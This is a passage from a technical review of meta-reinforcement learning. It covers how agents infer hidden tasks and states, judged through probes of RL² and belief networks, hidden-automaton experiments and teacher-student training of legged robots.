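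The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that carrying the task's identity between episodes is enough to explain the behaviour. Alver and Precup did not examine the activations. A single result reveals which task it is, so the Bayesian belief jumps from complete uncertainty to certainty, and an agent that remembered only that left was rewarded would behave identically. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the agent's memory would distinguish seven wins in ten from one win in one.

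Alver and Precup also use their account to explain reported failures. For example, an RL² agent trained to make a simulated ant run forward could not make it run backward because, they argue, that task was outside the training distribution. They attribute poor results with sparse rewards to the agent being unable to update its belief without an immediate reward. But an ideal observer could update its belief in that case, because finding nothing at the left end of the corridor proves that the goal is at the right end. The agent must therefore have failed to learn to use such evidence.

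Their account fits Alchemy less well. In this benchmark, which Wang and colleagues released in 2021, each task has a known hidden structure. Alver and Precup report that a memory-based agent that did not receive the task's identity during training did about as well as a random policy. They suggest that the benchmark is too complex for the agent to form an accurate belief. A low score alone cannot establish this, because the agent might have inferred the structure but failed to plan with it. Giving the agent the true structure as an input tests whether it can plan with it, and giving it the exact belief tests whether it can act well under the uncertainty a real learner faces.

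### Training the belief on known labels

If inferring the task is the bottleneck, engineers can train that inference directly. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) adds a belief network that learns to predict the true task from the agent's history. The task labels are privileged information, available in the simulator during training but not to the deployed agent.

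Training a network on the true task $w$ has the same target as training it on the exact belief, as long as the network outputs probabilities and its loss is $-\log b(w\mid\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the history. This is because each label is a random draw from the correct belief, which the simulator provides without extra computation. For example, over many episodes with seven wins in ten pulls, the true win rates that serve as labels follow the distribution Beta(8, 4), so a network that minimises its average loss has to output that distribution.

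The belief about the task also does not depend on which policy produced the history. In the notation of Humplik and colleagues, with states $x$,

$$p(w\mid\tau_{0:t})\;\propto\;p(w)\,p_0(x_0\mid w)\prod_{t'=0}^{t-1}P(r_{t'},x_{t'+1}\mid x_{t'},a_{t'},w).$$

The policy's action probabilities drop out because the policy does not take $w$ as input. The belief network can therefore learn from episodes that earlier versions of the agent produced.

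The networks that choose actions and predict future reward take the output of the belief network's second-to-last layer as input, but their training signals do not change the belief network. Humplik and colleagues compared this design with a plain LSTM agent much like RL², and with an agent that was also trained to predict the same labels from its own layers as a side task. Most experiments used 100 training tasks and 1,000 new ones for evaluation.

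When trained with labels for the full task description, the belief agent beat every unsupervised agent on four control problems. In one, a simulated cheetah had to find an unknown target speed, and in another, a rolling robot had to find a target from noisy rewards. The belief agent did not beat every unsupervised agent in a simpler search task when trained with an algorithm that could not reuse old episodes and so gave the belief network too little data.

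In Numpad, the hardest environment, the rolling robot had to visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a hidden order and remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. The belief agent did better there than the agent with the side task. Both used the same labels, so this comparison better isolates the effect of separate training than the comparison with the plain LSTM, where the labels themselves may explain the gain. However, the belief agent had an additional network, which may also have helped.

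Humplik and colleagues also examined the network's belief in Numpad, where the probability of the true sequence rose sharply whenever the robot found another correct tile. After two correct tiles, the network favoured the second tile's neighbours as candidates for the third, which matches the rules for allowed sequences. These observations illustrate individual episodes and don't test the network against the exact belief. Their bandit, with 20 arms and 100 pulls, would allow such a test, because the exact belief about each arm follows from counting its wins and losses.

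Alver and Precup point out that giving RL² the belief network's output did not change the kind of behaviour it finally learned. They take this as a sign that RL² already infers the task by itself. Separate training can still make a solution easier to find or more accurate, even if reward alone eventually leads to the same strategy.

### Learning the task without labels

Labels are not always available. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict observations and rewards instead. The model has one vector for the task, which stays fixed, and another for the state, which changes at every step. The policy's reward signal does not alter either vector.

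The experiment measured what the vectors encoded in a five-by-five grid with a goal hidden in one of 21 cells. A linear classifier, trained on 800 trials and tested on 200, had to predict the goal from each vector. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages storing information in the task vector.

| Model | Goal predicted from task vector | Goal predicted from state vector |
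|---|---|---|
| Two vectors, $\beta=1$ | 44% | 47% |
| Two vectors, $\beta=0.1$ | 81% | 34% |
| Two vectors, $\beta=0.01$ | 91% | 44% |
| State vector only (5 numbers) | – | 48% |

Guessing among 21 cells would be right about 5% of the time, so the state vector still contained a good deal of information about the task, and the separation was only partial. The agent with $\beta=0.1$ earned more in later episodes than the one with $\beta=1$, but lowering $\beta$ further to 0.01 barely changed the rewards, although the task vector became more accurate.

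The true goal is again an imperfect target. If the agent has visited 10 of the 21 cells without finding the goal, the correct belief gives each remaining cell a probability of 1/11, and even a perfect memory would allow only 9% accuracy. Akuzawa and colleagues tested the vectors at the end of four episodes, which usually gave the agent time to search. An accuracy of 91% could be close to the limit, but confirming this would require comparing each prediction with the cells the agent had visited.

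In their experiments, separate training did not always lead to better behaviour. Their agent got the most reward on two simulated robots with hidden velocities, including one whose physical parameters varied between tasks. In the grid, it did about as well as RL², which learns everything from reward. RL² also beat VariBAD, another method that trains its belief model separately. VariBAD assumes that only the task is hidden, so its model was wrong for these environments. A separately trained belief can therefore be worse than a jointly trained memory when its designers make the wrong assumptions about what the agent can observe.

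### Recent task vectors and what their plots can show

Two newer systems also prevent the policy's training signal from changing the task encoder, but the evidence about what their encoders represent comes largely from plots. Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) describe one of them, CRAFT, in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. CRAFT infers the task from states and rewards, without the agent's actions. They trained it on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, and tested it on five others, with 50 variants of each.

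CRAFT succeeded in 69% of attempts on the training tasks and 19% on the new ones. VariBAD succeeded in 45% and 10%, and an extension of VariBAD called SDVT in 66% and 24%. The learning curves also show CRAFT doing better than RL² on the training tasks. This comparison is weak evidence for separate training, because CRAFT also replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, a network that can use the whole history at once.

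Soufi Enayati and colleagues examine the five-number task vectors by plotting pairs of dimensions, a three-dimensional projection and a heat map of each task's average. Some tasks form clusters, and related tasks tend to have large values in the same dimensions. The plots do not measure how accurately a probe could identify a new episode's task, and the averages hide differences between the 50 variants. The clusters could also reflect the policy's behaviour, since a robot arm moves differently when it opens a door than when it pushes a block. Leaving out the actions does not prevent this, because the states still show the movements. Leaving them out can also make an object's mass harder to infer, since the actions indicate how hard the robot pushed.

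In *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a task encoder on a simplified body with almost no dynamics, then reuse it on four simulated robots. The four kinds of task are running forward at a target speed, running backward at a target speed, reaching a target position in front, and reaching one behind. The task vectors form four separate clusters when plotted in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together.

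The clusters are much less surprising than they would be for an agent trained on reward, because the encoder was trained partly to predict the true task category. They also do not show whether the vector distinguishes a target speed of 1 m/s from one of 3 m/s. The robots' accurate tracking is not evidence that the encoder inferred the target value, because the rule that generates their commands takes that value as an input. A probe for the target speed, trained on some speeds and tested on others, would give the error in metres per second at each step. Comparing that error with the spread of the exact belief would show how much of it was avoidable.

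## Hidden automata: reward and knowledge of the state measured separately

For bandits, a fair probe has to target the exact belief instead of the true win rate. Allchin avoids this complication by using a simple machine, a finite automaton, and hiding its state. The symbols the agent has already seen determine that state with certainty, so missing evidence cannot explain a trained agent's failure to represent it.

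### Steering a machine with a hidden state

A finite automaton has a set of states $Q$, an alphabet of symbols $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. Its transition function $\delta$ maps each state and symbol to the next state, $q_{t+1}=\delta(q_t,a_t)$. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. The symbol 1 switches between them and 0 leaves the state unchanged, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The automaton starts in the even state, which is also its only accepting state.

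In Allchin's environment, the agent picks the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and nothing otherwise. An episode of six symbols might go like this:

| Step | Who picks | Symbol | State afterwards |
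|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | environment | 1 | odd |
| 2 | agent | 0 | odd |
| 3 | environment | 1 | even |
| 4 | environment | 1 | odd |
| 5 | agent | 0 | odd |
| 6 | agent | 1 | even, reward 1 |

Before the last step the state is odd, so the agent has to pick 1. It can determine this only if it has kept track of all five earlier symbols.

The parity changes within an episode, so it is a state variable. Each agent learns on a single machine whose rules stay the same throughout training, so this set-up has no context features. The experiments test whether reward teaches an agent to track a hidden quantity, not whether it can work out which of several environments it is in.

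### Reward, probe and capacity

Because the machine is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible play by working backwards from the end. Let $V(q,r)$ be the highest achievable probability of finishing in an accepting state, starting from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and let $p$ be the chance that the agent controls a step. Then

$$V(q,0)=\mathbf{1}[q\in F],\qquad V(q,r)=p\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)+(1-p)\,\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1).$$

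With one step left in the parity task, the agent controls the step with probability 0.5 and can then always win. Otherwise the symbol is random and wins half the time. The value is therefore $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ from either state, even or odd. Because both states have the same value with one step left, their value is also 0.75 with any larger number of steps left. An agent that keeps count can therefore pick any symbol early on without reducing its expected reward, as long as it picks correctly at the end.

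An agent's normalised reward is its success rate divided by this optimum. Random play wins half of all parity episodes, which gives a normalised reward of 0.67, so an agent that has learned nothing can still appear to score well.

The optimum is a fair standard here because an agent with a good enough memory could reach it. In noisier environments, a reference policy with access to the hidden state has an unfair advantage. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests language-model agents on problems such as undetected shifts in demand, therefore compares them with a Bayesian policy that also lacks access to the hidden state. Otherwise, an agent's shortfall would combine the reward it lost by failing to infer the state with the reward it lost by failing to act on what it had inferred.

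The second measurement uses a linear probe trained to predict the automaton's state from the activations that the policy uses to choose its action. The probe is scored by how far it exceeds the majority baseline.

The third is what the same architecture can learn when trained directly on the true states. A GRU, a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM, reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so any failure of the GRU under reward is a failure of learning. A transformer that saw the full history reached only 0.54 on longer parity sequences. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had already turned parity into a reinforcement learning task and given a reason for this weakness. Changing one symbol out of $n$ alters a transformer's final output by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$, while the correct answer flips. *Transformers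 Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found that transformers can still simulate such automata within the training lengths, but less reliably when the labels are sparse.

### What reward alone teaches

Allchin compared the algorithms A2C and PPO, each with two ways of assigning credit. A2C makes an action more likely when the return is higher than a learned prediction. PPO does this too, but it reuses each batch of episodes for several updates and limits how much those updates can change the policy. Full credit treats every action as equally responsible for the final reward, while discounted credit counts earlier actions for less.

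In the second task, mod 3, the symbols are binary digits, and the automaton accepts numbers divisible by 3. The state is the remainder so far, and a new digit $a$ changes it from $q$ to $2q+a$ modulo 3. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: reward | Mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
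| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

Before the PPO runs, Allchin wrote down which results would indicate that the weak algorithm was the problem and which would indicate that the sparse reward was. PPO raised the probe gap in all four comparisons, while discounting raised it in some and lowered it in others, so the algorithm mattered more. PPO's results still varied widely between runs, and its gap on parity was less than half a supervised GRU's gap of roughly +0.46.

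Giving A2C five times as much training helped on mod 3 but not on parity. On mod 3, the normalised reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from +0.02 to +0.34, so the agent had not trained long enough before. On parity, the agent was still at the level of random play after 30,000 updates, with a probe gap of +0.02.

Larger counters are harder for PPO too. The table shows the mod $k$ tasks, again with five runs each. The reference agent has an extra loss that trains its network to predict the true state, using privileged labels from the simulator.

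| $k$ | PPO's normalised reward | PPO's probe gap as a share of the reference agent's | Reward gained by adding the state loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 | +0.43 |

The decline is uneven, but agents clearly learn a smaller share of the state from reward at $k=11$ than at $k=3$. The figure for $k=2$ is probably too low. In that task the state is the last digit, and an agent that always picks 0 makes the last digit 0 three quarters of the time. Such an agent can have a gap of at most 0.25 over the majority baseline, and PPO's gap was 0.26. Any agent that steers its machine into a few states raises the baseline, which makes raw gaps hard to compare between agents.

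### What helps besides reward

The state loss made little difference where PPO already learned the state, and it helped most on the large counters. State labels are available only when the automaton is known, so Allchin also tried losses that need no labels. Training the network to predict the current symbol did not help on parity or mod 3 and sometimes lowered the reward. This is unsurprising, because half of the symbols are random.

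Prediction becomes useful when the observations carry some information about the state. Allchin added an extra symbol to every observation, which identified the new state with probability $\beta$ and was otherwise noise. A second loss trained the network to predict this symbol before seeing it. On mod 5, $\beta=0.1$ was enough for prediction to help. The table also includes another aid, a hold action that leaves the state unchanged, so an agent in the accepting state can stay there.

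| Version of mod 5 | Normalised reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| With a hold action | 0.89 | +0.27 |
| Extra symbol, always noise, with prediction loss | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Extra symbol, $\beta=0.1$, no prediction loss | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Extra symbol, $\beta=0.1$, with prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the better observations rather than the prediction loss. The loss mattered more on episodes longer than any in training, where it raised the normalised reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The original version's 0.50 is an average of only three runs, and another five runs averaged 0.72, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

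Allchin gave agents an extra reward at each step for moving to a state with a higher optimal value, which raised the probe gap to +0.30 on parity and +0.35 on mod 3. The parity result is puzzling because even and odd have the same optimal value until the episode ends, so a bonus based on $V(q,r)$ would not distinguish them before then. The bonus may have used a version of the value that ignores the time left, or may have helped by making the reward less noisy.

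More frequent reward does not necessarily help. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path through a grid. A wrong step sends the agent back, so it has to remember the parts of the path it has found. An agent with RetNet, a recent type of memory, succeeded in 16% of episodes when rewarded only for success. Adding reward for progress along the path raised this to 75%, but adding equally frequent reward for re-entering familiar squares instead lowered it to 7%. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not probe the memories, but their results fit Allchin's account, in which an agent learns to remember something only if its reward depends on it.

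All of Allchin's extra losses train the same network as the reward, so their success is evidence that a richer training signal helps, not that separating representation from policy does. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) separates the two. A predictor network reads the history and estimates the probability that the current policy will complete the task later in the episode. The actor receives the predictor's features but cannot change them. On two tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must visit some coloured landmarks while avoiding others, a linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from the predictor's activations with 99.6% accuracy, though this figure is hard to judge without a majority baseline. On one of these tasks, the agent also earned more reward than two methods that receive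 the automaton's state as an input, although those methods trained their policies differently.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that such features are sufficient for optimal control if different automaton states have different chances of success. This assumption is plausible for landmarks, since a robot that has visited two out of three is closer to finishing. Parity violates it because even and odd have the same chance of success under both random play (0.5) and optimal play (0.75), so a predictor trained to predict success would not learn to tell them apart. Their chances do differ under a policy that favours 0, but the difference is tiny except near the end.

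### Not encoding the state and not acting well on it

Two of Allchin's tasks have similarly poor rewards but opposite probe results. One is the checksum of EAN product barcodes, which multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and requires the sum to be divisible by 10. Allchin extracted a 20-state automaton from code that checks this rule. The other task, ends_with_1000, accepts any sequence whose last four symbols are 1000.

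| Task | Normalised reward | Probe gap | Allchin's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAN checksum | 0.18 | +0.03 | perception gap: the state is not encoded |
| ends_with_1000 | 0.41 | +0.62 | planning gap: the state is decodable, control is poor |

In the checksum task, a supervised GRU learned the state perfectly once it had about 104,000 training examples, so the architecture was adequate. A random digit completes a valid code one time in ten, and the best policy succeeds with probability $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1=0.55$. Random play therefore has a normalised reward of $0.1/0.55\approx0.18$, the same as the trained agent. The agent had learned nothing useful, not even a way to earn reward without tracking the state.

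The result for ends_with_1000 is harder to interpret because the best policy does not need the state. The agent can see how many steps remain, so it only has to pick 1 with four steps left and 0 on the last three. Each symbol is then right with probability 0.75, which gives the optimal success rate of $0.75^4\approx0.32$. The low reward therefore does not show that the agent knew the state and failed to use it. An agent that ignored the countdown and always picked the next symbol of the pattern would have a normalised reward of about 0.46, close to the observed 0.41, so the trained agent's main problem may have been that it used the countdown poorly. The high probe score is also weak evidence that the agent learned about the task, because the state depends only on the last four symbols, which a recurrent network may retain without such learning.

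Allchin used a similar task, ends_with_101, to test whether agents use the state in such cases, and does not claim that it goes unused. Editing the activations along the direction that encodes the state produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of equal size. In two of the five runs, the edits did no better than random ones. In seven agents trained with auxiliary losses, the edits produced the predicted action 32% to 68% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. A representation induced by an auxiliary loss can therefore influence the policy.

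Reward alone would not have revealed which kind of failure had occurred. On the nine tasks where agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimal reward, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Lambrechts and colleagues found that return and information in memory tend to rise together, but they compared agents within one environment. Allchin compared results across tasks, some of which require much more from memory than others.

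Language models provide a clearer case of an agent that has good information about the state but controls the automaton badly. Allchin turned the automata into text-based tools and used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mod 7. Each episode had eight symbols, and the model controlled 80% of them. Five of six runs came close to the optimal reward, but four of those five then collapsed to below random play. After one collapse, the normalised reward was 0.06, yet a probe could still read the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, where chance was at most 0.20. The same probe had scored 0.87 before training, so the model did not get this information from reinforcement learning. For the same reason, these runs could not show whether reward creates a representation that the model does not already have.

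*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar split in a navigation task. In three cases, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway. When the model reasoned before acting, its actions matched its beliefs more closely, although the state could be decoded less precisely from its activations.

### Why later random symbols hide an early choice

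Many of the tasks on which agents fail to encode the state are permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is one, because 1 swaps even and odd and 0 leaves both unchanged, and so are the mod $k$ counters with odd $k$. The mod 2 counter is not, because the digit 0 takes both of its states to the same next state. When a machine merges states like this, a few recent symbols are often enough to determine its state. In a permutation automaton, changing one symbol at the start of the episode still changes the state at the end.

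Allchin suggests that this structure makes it hard to assign credit for early actions. In the parity task, a random symbol from the environment makes even and odd equally likely whatever the agent picked before it, so the final reward contains no information about that choice. In the larger counters, the choice's effect on the reward roughly halves with each random symbol. The effect does not fade in a machine with an accepting state that it can never leave, since a good early choice secures the reward permanently.

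For a step with $s$ further steps after it, Allchin proves that the expected training signal is at most proportional to

$$\big(c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $c$ is the probability that the agent controls a step, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. For parity $\sigma=0$, so with $c=0.5$ the bound falls to 0.1% after ten steps. For mod 5 $\sigma\approx0.81$, and the bound is still at 37%. The proof assumes that the agent's later choices do not react to its earlier ones or to later symbols. An untrained agent may behave like this, but one that has learned to count does not.

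This cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that keeps count can pick anything early in a parity episode, so it loses little if those choices receive no credit. It must learn to remember the early symbols until the last step, where its choice does matter. Parity makes that hard too, because if the agent forgets just one random symbol, even and odd are equally likely and remembering the others doesn't help. In mod 3, an agent that forgets one symbol can still rule out one of the three remainders, so an imperfect memory already earns some extra reward. That may be why longer training fixed A2C's failure on mod 3 but not on parity.

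Neither argument explains why mod 11 is harder than mod 3, because $\sigma$ gets closer to 1 as the counter grows, so the bound allows a stronger signal. Allchin presents the credit problem as a possible mechanism but has not shown that it determines what happens in training.

### The test on 153 new automata

To check the pattern on automata not designed to show it, Allchin generated 153 at random, each with three to seven states and two or three symbols, and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the probe if average recovery was below 0.5. If it passed but the agents' normalised reward was below 0.85, Allchin counted it as a planning gap. Supervised GRUs could learn the states almost perfectly.

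| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, reward low | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, predicted hard to steer | 65 | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation, predicted easy to steer | 38 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Not permutation | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Agents failed the probe on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. The permutation property is a useful warning because engineers can check for it in the transition table before training, but its absence does not guarantee success. Allchin tested several structural properties and found none that explains the 20 other failures. In the original set of 15 tasks, the permutation property and a measure of how well the agent can steer the machine together separated the hard tasks from the easy ones perfectly. The steering measure added little on the new automata, where agents failed on 86% of the permutation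 automata predicted to be hard to steer and 79% of those predicted to be easy.

The result does not depend much on how Allchin measured it. Nonlinear probes also failed on 103 of the 106 automata. With data from random play, the number of permutation automata that failed rose from 86 to 93, because steering had inflated some of the earlier scores. The share of permutation automata that failed stayed between 75% and 87% for recovery thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

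In this population, agents rarely earned high reward without learning the state. Of the 106 automata on which the agent failed the probe, only 2 had a normalised reward of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48. The probe therefore mainly helped diagnose failures that were already visible in the reward, and it seldom showed that a successful agent had not learned the state.

The failure rates also apply only to PPO trained for 6,000 updates. A2C's late success on mod 3 shows that a longer run can turn a failure into a success. The rates don't estimate how often agents fail on automata in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The kind that is hard to steer makes up only about 1% of random machines that pose a real challenge.

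Permutation automata occur in practice, as the EAN checksum shows, but they may be uncommon in everyday workflows. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, covering areas including procurement, hospital billing, loan applications and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all seven.

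## Walking robots: training the representation on simulator parameters

Humplik and colleagues trained a belief network on task labels that only the simulator could supply. Engineers who build walking robots do something similar on a much larger scale, and this has become the main practical use of known parameters. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that researchers usually train walking policies in simulation and then transfer them to real robots. The simulator holds the exact friction of the ground, the weight on the robot's back and the height of every step.

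Outdoors, the robot has none of these values. Cameras and laser scanners cannot reliably measure how slippery or soft the ground is, and snow, water and tall grass hide its shape. Many walking robots are therefore "blind", meaning they use only proprioception, the sensing of their own joint angles, joint speeds and body motion. They have to infer what they are standing on from how their legs respond.

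Many engineers use the simulator's values to train part of the network. OpenAI instead relied on domain randomisation and a recurrent memory for its robot hand. The simulator's values include context features, such as the payload, and state variables, such as the height of the ground under each foot. The designs below often treat both kinds alike.

### A teacher that receives the terrain and a student that does not

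*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo et al., 2020) trains a blind controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal in two stages. In the first, a teacher policy receives 71 privileged numbers, including the ground heights around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any external push. An encoder turns them into a vector $\bar l_t$ of 64 numbers, and further layers combine this vector with the robot's own measurements to choose an action $\bar a_t$. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and these layers together.

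In the second stage, a student network receives only proprioception, including a history of the last 100 time steps, or 2 seconds. It learns to match both the teacher's action and the teacher's vector:

$$\mathcal{L}=(\bar a_t-a_t)^2+(\bar l_t-l_t)^2.$$

The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher supplies the target for every state the student reaches, so the student also trains on the awkward positions its own mistakes lead to. Only the student runs on real robots. It controlled two of them through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

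For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a student network with a 0.4-second history on reward alone. It never learned to balance and walk, while the same network trained by imitation did, which is good evidence that the two-stage method made learning easier. Reward alone can work, though, since later researchers have trained blind walking policies that way. Dropping the second term of the loss, so that the student copied only actions, made it worse at climbing steps but not at handling slopes or pushes. A longer history also helped most on steps.

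Imitation has a drawback when the student cannot tell which situation it is in. If the teacher lifts a foot 10 cm on flat ground and 20 cm before a step, a student that has not yet touched the step minimizes its squared error by lifting its foot about 15 cm, which may be wrong in both cases. Touching the step gives the student the missing information. In one test, ANYmal's left front foot normally rose no more than 12.9 cm, hit a step 16.8 cm high, and rose up to 22.5 cm on the next attempt.

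### Reading the student's activations

After training, Lee and colleagues froze the student and trained a decoder to reconstruct the privileged values from one of its intermediate layers. The decoder is a nonlinear probe with 196 hidden units, and it gives an uncertainty along with each estimate. Its outputs changed sensibly on the real robot:

| Situation | Decoder's output |
|---|---|
| A foot hits a step | Estimated ground height in front rises, with more uncertainty |
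| The robot walks onto a wet whiteboard | Estimated friction falls at the first slip |
| Someone adds a 10 kg payload | A downward force on the body |
| The robot pushes through dense vegetation | A force opposing the motion |

The estimated friction stayed low on the whiteboard and rose again about 2 seconds after the robot left it. The student's history is also 2 seconds long, so the estimate may have recovered only when the last slip dropped out of the input. Training never included a payload, and the decoder did not output mass, so it could represent the extra weight only as a force.

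Lee and colleagues regard the reconstructions as a strong indicator that the policy builds an internal representation of its environment and uses it to make decisions. The first part of this claim is well supported but unsurprising, because the loss trained the student to reproduce a vector that the teacher had computed entirely from privileged values. The decoder also received the robot's current measurements, so it may have inferred some of the reconstructed values from those. Showing that the policy uses the representation requires other evidence. The researchers measured how sensitive the commanded foot height was to each past input, and found that the input from the moment of collision still affected it while the robot climbed the step. The policy therefore used its record of the collision, though not necessarily the terrain estimate that the decoder recovered.

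### RMA: estimating a vector that reward has shaped

*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) also used two stages, but kept the first policy instead of training a student to replace it. The privileged input has 17 numbers: the mass and position of the payload (3), the strength of each motor (12), the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t=\mu(e_t)$, which the policy receives along with the robot's state. The encoder and the policy learn together from reward.

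A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last half second of states and actions. Its loss is the squared error $\lVert\hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2$. On the real robot, this module replaces the encoder and updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

RMA thus separates learning to infer the conditions from learning to act, but reward still determines what there is to infer. The encoder can drop any difference between environments that does not affect how the robot should walk. Kumar and colleagues compared this design with several others in simulation, changing the conditions about once a second on average:

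| What the policy receives | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| The true vector | 76.2% |
| The estimated vector (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Nothing; one policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| A vector that never adapts | 52.1% |

Estimating the physical values gave worse results than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues point out that some parameters have identical effects on what the robot can observe, and that the vector does not have to be correct as long as it leads to the right action.

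The two indistinguishable pendulums from earlier, with $(g,l,m)=(10,1,1)$ and $(20,2,0.25)$, show how this can hurt performance. If they are equally common, a network trained on squared error will predict their average, $(15,1.5,0.625)$. The torque needed to cancel gravity is proportional to $mgl$, which is 10 for both real pendulums but 14.1 for the average one. A policy that used this estimate would apply 41% too much torque. A learned vector could avoid this error by encoding only $g/l$ and $ml^2$, which are the same for both pendulums.

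The result in the table still depends on the list of parameters. Twelve of the 17 numbers were motor strengths, which varied by at most 10% in training and may have been hard to estimate from half a second of walking. A shorter list of parameters with more visible effects might have given a better result.

The learned vector is also harder to interpret. When the robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the eight components changed and stayed changed after the robot regained its rhythm. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the module had detected the slippery surface. That is plausible, but the components have no units, and the robot was also using more torque than before. Testing a friction probe on new combinations of friction and payload could show whether these components respond specifically to friction.

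An estimated vector can also be inaccurate when the teacher encodes things the robot cannot sense. *PA-LOCO* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the student's weaker performance to the gap between its vector and the teacher's, and adds a small network, trained on reward, to correct the student's actions. It also uses separate encoders for external forces, terrain and the robot's state, because a single vector made it hard to tell a push from a change in speed. *RAIWAY* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap by training the teacher and student together and penalising the teacher for using a vector that the student cannot predict from its sensor history.

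### SWAQ: known values that shape the memory only during training

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, a different group from the one behind the ball-balancing hand, ask whether the policy needs to receive an estimate at all. Their method, SWAQ, has a single training stage. A recurrent memory and one further layer turn the robot's history into a vector $h_t$ of 256 numbers. Two paths lead from this vector. One passes through two more layers to the action. The other tries to reconstruct what the simulator will report at the next step: the body's velocity, the robot's measurements without noise, and the ground height at 54 points. The total loss is

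$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

where the first term trains the policy on reward and the second is the reconstruction error. Both change the memory. After training, engineers remove the reconstruction path, so the deployed policy never receives a reconstructed value. The targets are all state variables. Friction and mass vary in training, but the network does not have to reconstruct them.

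| Design | Trained on reward | Trained on known values | What the deployed robot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Teacher's encoder and policy | Student, through the teacher's vector and actions | Student |
| RMA | Encoder and policy | Adaptation module, through the encoder's vector | Policy and adaptation module |
| SWAQ | Memory and policy | Memory and reconstruction path | Memory and policy |

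The robot can detect an obstacle from a single collision, but not the obstacle's shape. When its foot first struck a step on a simulated staircase, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, compared with a true value of about 0.3. The estimate overshot to more than 0.5 radians after 0.42 seconds and approached the true slope only after about a second, when the robot had a foot firmly on the first step.

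### What the layer-by-layer probes measure

Pan and colleagues froze the trained policy and fitted linear probes to three successive layers, using separate environments for training and testing. The last of these layers has 128 units and comes directly before the action. They probed each layer for the true values and also for the network's own reconstructions of them. In the last layer, the $R^2$ values were:

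| Quantity | True value | Network's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ground heights at 54 points | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The second column is higher partly because the reconstruction and the last layer's activations are both computed from $h_t$. The true terrain also includes features that a blind robot has not touched yet, which no probe could decode from its activations.

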